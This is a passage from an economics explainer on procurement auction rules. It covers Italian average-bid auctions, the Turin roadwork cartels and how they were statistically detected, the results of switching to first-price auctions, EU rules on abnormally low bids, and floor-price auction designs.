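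Prices depend on the details of the rule. If the winner is the price closest to the average from below, firms won't keep bidding the same price, because any one of them can win outright by bidding one cent less. Albano and colleagues show that a firm with a large cost advantage may have to bid lower than in a first-price auction. If the firms' costs are 50, 70 and 80, the firm with a cost of 50 must bid 60 to bring the average down to its rival's 70, whereas a bid just under 70 would win a first-price auction. If no firm has such a large advantage, firms randomize their bids and the buyer can't predict the price.

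The Italian rule pushes in the opposite direction, because it rewards a discount just below an average, which means a price just above an average. If every other firm offers a discount of 10%, a firm that offers none wins. The first step excludes its bid from the averages but keeps it in the auction, so the cutoff is 10% and its bid is the only one below the cutoff. Once every firm offers no discount, none gains by offering one, because the rule would exclude its bid. Conley and Decarolis conclude that if each firm submits one bid, the only equilibrium is for every firm to offer no discount. The authority then pays the full reserve price to a firm chosen by lottery.

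In practice, firms offered discounts above zero, but the discounts lost their connection with costs. Conley and Decarolis compared 802 average-bid auctions for roadworks in northern Italy with 232 first-price auctions from the same period, 2005 to 2010. Firms farther from the work site offered smaller discounts in the first-price auctions, as one would expect if distance adds to costs, but not in the average-bid auctions. In the latter, characteristics of the firm and the contract explained only 13% of the variation in discounts. This rose to 66% once the analysis allowed each auction its own average level, because firms were mostly matching one another. The winner's discount was on average only 0.2 percentage points above the next one down, compared with 5.1 points in first-price auctions.

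### Moving the cutoff

Bids can also move the average that other firms are aiming at. Suppose 43 independent firms offer discounts between 17% and 18%, and one group controls another seven bids. It submits one bid of 18.1% and six of 56%. The rule sets aside five of the six 56% bids, but the sixth stays in and raises the first average to about 18.5%. The sixth is the only remaining bid above that average, so the second average is 56%. The highest discount below 56% is 18.1%, so the group wins. Bidders in Turin called the extreme offers "supporting bids" because they had no chance of winning and were submitted only to help a partner.

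In 2008 a court in Turin ruled that eight cartels, with 95 firms in total, had rigged the city's roadwork auctions between 2000 and 2003. These firms were at most a tenth of those in the market, but won about 80% of the auctions in the surrounding region. Police recordings and confessions showed that the cartels competed with one another, some trying to raise the average and others to lower it. An independent firm could sometimes beat them by bidding near the usual winning discount of 17% to 18%.

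Conley and Decarolis used these known cartels to check how well two statistical tests detect coordination. One looks for groups of firms that enter the same auctions unusually often, and the other for groups whose bids shift the trimmed average more than the bids of comparable firms do. The second test clearly detected six of the eight cartels. They also applied the tests to the 802 later auctions, where nobody had proved collusion, and found signs of coordinated groups in at least 30% of them.

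The coordination probably saved the authorities money. In theory, discounts would have been zero without it, whereas the average winning discount in the later auctions was 13.4%, or about €42,000 per contract. This saving assumes that firms would otherwise have reached the zero-discount equilibrium, which nobody has observed. It is also a saving only compared with that very expensive outcome, and the average winning discount in the first-price auctions was higher, at 29%.

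An exclusion rule can also change who enters the ranking. The average-bid auctions attracted 51 bids each, compared with seven for the first-price auctions. Some of the firms missing from the first-price auctions were probably too inefficient to compete on price. Others may have existed only to submit supporting bids. Of 774 firms that had bid regularly in average-bid auctions but stayed out of nearby first-price ones, 159 belonged to groups that the tests had flagged. But flagged firms were no more likely than others to stay out, so these numbers don't show how many firms existed only to support other bids.

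### What happened when Turin stopped trimming

After the collusion case became public, the municipality of Turin replaced average-bid auctions with first-price auctions in January 2003, and the surrounding county followed two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which kept other authorities from copying it. Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, compares how results changed in Turin with how they changed at similar authorities that had to keep the old rule. The contracts were simple public works, mostly on roads, with reserve prices between €300,000 and €5 million. The ranges come from different comparison groups and sets of controls:

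| Effect of the switch to first-price auctions | Municipality | County |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount (points of the reserve price) | +12 to +14 | +8 to +9 |
| Cost overruns (points of the reserve price) | +4 to +7 | 0 to +2, not significant |
| Delay in finishing (% of the contract's length) | +19 to +39 | +8 to +13, not significant |
| Days from opening the bids to awarding the contract | +24 to +34 | +35 to +59 |

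The suspicion behind the old rule had some basis. In the municipality, overruns were larger and work finished later than under the old rule, and the larger overruns offset between a third and a half of the savings from lower prices. But the net gain was still 6 to 8 points in the municipality and 7 to 8.5 in the county, not counting the cost of delays. Excluding the best-looking bids had therefore been costing both authorities money.

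The county's better results may be due to screening. Under first-price auctions, an authority's engineers can ask a firm to justify its price and reject a bid they find unrealistic. Decarolis uses the number of days before the award as a rough measure of how thoroughly they did this, and by that measure the county screened more. The county's winning discounts rose by about a third less than the municipality's, but its overruns and delays hardly grew. Firms that expect screening submit less extreme bids, so screening also changes the scores. The net saving was about the same for both authorities, and the county avoided most of the construction delays.

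The evidence for lower prices is stronger than the evidence for worse performance. With a separate time trend for each authority, the rise in the municipality's winning discount halved to about 6 points but remained clear, while the effects on overruns and delays were no longer statistically significant. The case for screening also rests on two authorities that differed in other ways. The county depended more on state transfers, so it had less room to pay for overruns, and roads were one of its few core tasks.

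Besides raising the price, a rule that picks winners almost at random may give the work to an inefficient firm. Decarolis (2018), in *Comparing public procurement auctions*, estimates firms' costs from their first-price bids and calculates what would have happened to the same contracts under average-bid auctions. Estimates of the minimum efficiency loss range from 11% to 41%.

### Asking before rejecting

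European Union law treats a suspiciously low price as a reason to investigate. Article 69 of Directive 2014/24, part of *Title II Rules on Public Contracts*, requires a buyer to ask for an explanation when a bid appears abnormally low. The firm can point to a cheaper production method, an original design or unusually favourable conditions. The buyer may reject the bid only if the evidence does not satisfactorily account for the low price, and must reject it if the price is low because the firm is breaking environmental, social or labour law. (The Commission has since proposed replacing the existing directives with a single regulation, as the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* announced in September 2026.)

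Inspecting low bids instead of excluding them changes what firms can gain from bidding low. An efficient firm that offers an honest 50% discount is certain to lose under the Italian rule, but under Article 69 it can win by showing how it will do the work at that price, so it still has a reason to base its bid on its costs. An unreliable firm has to produce a convincing explanation, which is harder than adjusting its discount to stay under a cutoff.

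The drawback of first-price auctions is that authorities have to screen the bids. Italy required these auctions for contracts above €1 million between 2008 and 2011. At authorities that had previously avoided them, going from opening the bids to awarding the contract took an average of 113 days, compared with 30 under average-bid auctions. Small authorities complained that they lacked the staff to screen bids, and in May 2011 the government allowed average-bid auctions again for contracts up to €5 million. The expense looks modest for a large authority. Decarolis's highest estimate of the extra screening time in Turin implies about €19,000 in engineers' wages per contract, against net savings of €80,000 to €100,000.

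A buyer who cannot inspect can still choose a cutoff that bidders cannot move. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, propose an auction in which the buyer announces a floor price in advance. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, but nobody may bid below the floor, and a lottery decides between firms that tie there. With a floor of 65, firms with costs of 50 and 60 both bid 65 and have equal chances, while a firm with a cost of 75 bids 75. No firm can do better by guessing what the others will bid, and supporting bids are useless because they cannot move the floor.

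Like capping the scores, the floor makes the best-looking options tie rather than excluding them. Lopomo and colleagues prove that this auction is the best possible for the buyer under certain conditions on how quality varies with cost. The buyer has to know enough about that relationship to set the floor. If low-cost firms are just as reliable as the others, the floor only raises the price and gives less efficient firms a chance to win.
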